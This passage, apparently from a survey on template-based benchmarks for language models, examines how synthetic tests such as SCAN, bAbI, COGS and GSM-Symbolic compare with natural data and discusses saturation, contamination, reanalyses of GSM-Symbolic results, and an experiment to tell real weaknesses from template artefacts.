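| One of each | 0.19 | 60% |

A synthetic split therefore predicted the order of two models on a natural split only a little better than a coin toss. But the synthetic splits didn't agree with one another either, and eight of the ten come from SCAN, so 44 of the 45 synthetic pairs include a SCAN split. On SCAN's *jump* split, five of the six kinds of model scored below 0.5%, so their order is mostly chance. Very low scores probably don't explain all of the disagreement, because the study found no overall link between average scores and agreement.

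COGS, whose sentences are much closer to ordinary English, had the highest average agreement with the other datasets (0.36). On splits that test longer inputs, its τ with GeoQuery was 0.54, compared with 0.23 between the two natural datasets. These figures are stronger evidence against SCAN as a guide to natural data than against generated sentences in general.

Tamari and colleagues compared how models ranked on bAbI, a synthetic test, with how they ranked on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. For the seven original bAbI tasks they used, the rank correlation (τ) was between −0.35 and 0.03. When they improved the test with new questions that combined those tasks, τ was 0.78.

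Some of that agreement arises because about half of the 20 or so models were pretrained, and pretraining helps on both tests. If ten pretrained models always beat ten others and the order within each group were random, τ would average 100/190, or 0.53. The observed τ was 0.78, so the new questions probably also help rank models within each group.

### When a test is solved

A test is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. The first two-colour set was saturated almost immediately, since text-davinci-003 answered every question correctly in the study that introduced it. Deveci and Ataman (2025) say that benchmarks saturate because models improve and because the test data probably ends up in the models' training data.

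bAbI was saturated too, until Tamari and colleagues reopened it with their combined questions. They then tried to repair the models' failure on these questions by changing the training data of T5. The table shows its accuracy on the new combinations.

| Training data | Seven tasks: examples | Seven tasks: correct (%) | Twelve tasks: examples | Twelve tasks: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stories | 63,000 | 49.6 | 108,000 | 67.4 |
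| Original stories with extra questions | 190,158 | 71.6 | 368,831 | 72.2 |
| New, more varied stories | 17,000 | 95.8 | 24,772 | 84.8 |

Training on varied stories worked far better than training on extra questions, with less than a tenth as many examples. The same sampling method produced the varied stories and the test, so some of the gain may come from how similar the two are. But the training data still left out some combinations. For instance, pronouns appeared only in stories about people moving around, not in those about people handing objects over.

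Even after this training, T5 could correctly answer where a person was and then answer "maybe" when asked whether the person was there. The old test missed this weakness because it never tested the same fact in both forms.

A solved template set is still useful for checking how further training has changed a model, as with the fall in the encoder models' scores on D3,3. *From Reasoning to Code* (Pennino and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a model to write programs in less common languages, then tested it on a harder version of GSM-Symbolic, a template set of school maths problems. After 1,500 steps of standard training, the model's accuracy had fallen from 58.8% to 20.1%. A reward that took answer length into account largely prevented the fall, so the model may have kept more of its mathematical ability than the low score suggests. Testing on the template set revealed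 the side effect, but finding its cause took another experiment.

### Contamination and fresh sentences

*Contamination* means that test material has entered a model's training data. Template sets are easy to contaminate because they are small and public. The sentences in *pred arg* come with their logical formulas, so training a model on that page would also expose it to the answers.

Training on test texts without their labels seems to do less harm. Dubey, in the *GenBench* proceedings (2024), further trained BERT, GPT-2 and Mistral-7B on unlabelled test texts from 25 classification tasks. This inflated the models' scores no more than training on other texts from the same source. The result may not hold for the two-colour sets, because anyone can work out their labels from the sentences.

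The usual remedy is to fill the templates again. Mirzadeh and colleagues did this in 2024 with GSM-Symbolic, which they built from 100 GSM8K problems. In one template, a cook peels n₁ pieces of food a minute and fries n₂ at a time, taking t minutes per batch. The time needed for N pieces is:

N/n₁ + (N/n₂) × t

With n₁ = 6, n₂ = 30, t = 10 and N = 90, the answer is 15 + 30 = 45 minutes. A program can choose other numbers and calculate the new answer. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses a version of GSM-Symbolic that draws new names and numbers for each problem.

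A model that has stored old answers fails when a template is given new fillers. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a person mixes two drinks and the original answer is 14 litres of water. A rewritten version accidentally changed the share of water in one drink, making the correct answer 13.4 litres, but Llama 4 Maverick still answered 14.

Testing a model with new fillers doesn't show whether it can generalise beyond a template if it has learned the template itself. A model trained on thousands of versions of the cook problem could learn the formula for that problem without being able to solve others.

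### What happened to the GSM-Symbolic result

Mirzadeh and colleagues created 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models. Scores fell on the new versions, and they concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of those models with a method that allows for differences between templates:

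log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁V + b₂γ + u

Here p is the chance of a right answer, V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and u is the difficulty of the template. The term γ measures the size of the numbers in a problem by adding their base-10 logarithms, so a problem containing 5, 20 and 100 gets 0.7 + 1.3 + 2 = 4. Without γ, the calculation showed a significant change for only eight of the 20 models. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adding γ, four of the eight changes were no longer significant.

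A non-significant result doesn't prove there was no drop, particularly with only 100 original problems. The follow-up tests are more informative because they suggest different causes for different models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a program and a computer did the arithmetic, so calculation was probably the difficulty. Długosz and colleagues found only two models for which learned patterns seemed to explain the whole drop.

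Newer models lose little on the new versions. The table shows some of Singh and colleagues' results.

| Model | Change from the originals to GSM-Symbolic (points) |
|---|---|
| Grok 3 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.9 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | −1.3 |
| o3 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −3.4 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | −5.2 |

The average change over 14 models and settings was −2.4 points. Judging from the reported absolute and relative changes, GPT-5 and o3 must have scored about 95 or 96% on GSM-Symbolic, and GPT-5.1 between 92 and 93%.

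Faulty templates could account for part of such a small drop. Singh and colleagues found a problem in which a man catches six fish but the text gives the weights of only three. The template had changed the number of fish without adding the missing weights. In a set of 100 templates, one that is faulty in every version can lower a model's score by a full percentage point.

They also rewrote the stories while keeping the numbers and answers, which gives a fresh test without new calculations. Scores fell by 4.0 points on average, but the drop varied with a filter that removed many of the rewritten problems that three other models had all solved. It was 2.3 points with no filter and 12.0 with the strictest one. The original problems weren't filtered this way, so the larger drops come partly from selecting harder questions.

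Random fillers can have the opposite effect and miss a model's failures. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched for the worst fillers by changing one name or number at a time and keeping the versions that drew the most unusual responses. They judged how unusual a response was by comparing the model's internal activity with its activity during correct responses to the same template. The search produced performance drops up to five times larger than random sampling did, in models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families. Such a search tests how badly a model can do, while a random sample estimates its average performance. The two-colour sets need no search, because a researcher can try every pair of colours.

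### From failure on templates to failure in use

Tamari and colleagues defend artificial tests by comparing them to "unit-tests", the checks that programmers run on small parts of a program. Passing them doesn't prove that the whole program works, but a failure is a warning. Applied to the two-colour sentences, the argument goes as follows:

1. A model that can match properties to objects in general can do so in a short sentence about a car and a house.
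2. This model can't do so in that sentence.
3. Therefore, it lacks the general ability.

The conclusion follows, so the dispute is about the second step. A wrong answer shows that the model didn't match the colours on this occasion. The model may still be able to match them if something odd about the sentence or the question caused the error.

There is good evidence that a model can fail a test because of how the questions are written, even when it has the ability being tested. BERT-base seemed to be guessing until researchers reworded the question. Recent models are also sensitive to form. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 97% on 100 GSM8K problems, but 82% after the researchers introduced one type of typing error. With extended reasoning, it fell from 96% to 73%. It could obviously do the arithmetic, since it solved nearly all the clean problems. The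 sensitivity varies between models, however. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic and found that its stronger models mostly coped with new wordings and formats.

Templates can also produce sentences that nobody would write. One in ConTest-NLI reads *Even getting the robot to succeed was tough, let alone the knapsack*. If a model gives a wrong answer about what follows from this sentence, we learn little about how well it handles *let alone*.

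The sharpest dispute concerns irrelevant details. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause with an unnecessary number to each problem, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, which they took as evidence of pattern matching. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the original clauses were never released, it used Opus to write new ones for 945 problems, and accuracy dropped by a similar amount. It then used GPT-5.5 to remove the clauses that were not truly irrelevant, which left only 117. On those, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

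This is a serious challenge to the original conclusion, because a reader may reasonably assume that any number in a problem is relevant. But the filter was inconsistent. It rejected a clause about last month's price as ambiguous, yet kept one about days off in an earlier month. A language model may also tend to keep clauses that rarely affect language models' answers. The drop still vanished when Opus did the filtering and kept about three times as many clauses, which strengthens the challenge, but people should judge the clauses too.

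Even if the objection is right about ability, the model may still fail in use. Whether a failure on templates predicts failure in use depends partly on how common the feature that caused it is in ordinary text. Typing errors and irrelevant numbers are common, so a model that mishandles them will make mistakes on ordinary text. Implausible phrases such as "struggling knapsacks" are rare, so a failure caused by one is less likely to recur in use.

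### Evidence that would decide

The competing explanations predict different results when a researcher keeps the structure of a sentence and changes how natural it is:

| Explanation | Original template | Template in more natural words | Ordinary sentence with the same structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Odd wording hides the ability | Wrong | Right | Right |
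| The model has learned only the template | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

For the two-colour task, a researcher could collect sentences from novels and news reports that mention two coloured objects, and have people label each object's colour. In some sentences, the colour word nearest the object being asked about would describe that object, and in others it would describe the other one. The researcher could then measure how much accuracy the model loses between the first group and the second. If it loses 40 points on templates and 35 on collected sentences, the model has a real weakness, but a loss of only 2 points on collected sentences would mean the problem lies in the templates.

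The researcher would need to repeat this for many models of similar size and training, because if some models were much stronger than others, their scores on almost any two tests would agree. ConTest-NLI already has generated and handwritten sentences for the same eight constructions, which is most of what the comparison needs, but Mackintosh and colleagues published no scores on their generated test sentences. Scores for each construction on both kinds of sentence would show whether a model that fails on *let alone* in templates also fails on it in sentences that people wrote.
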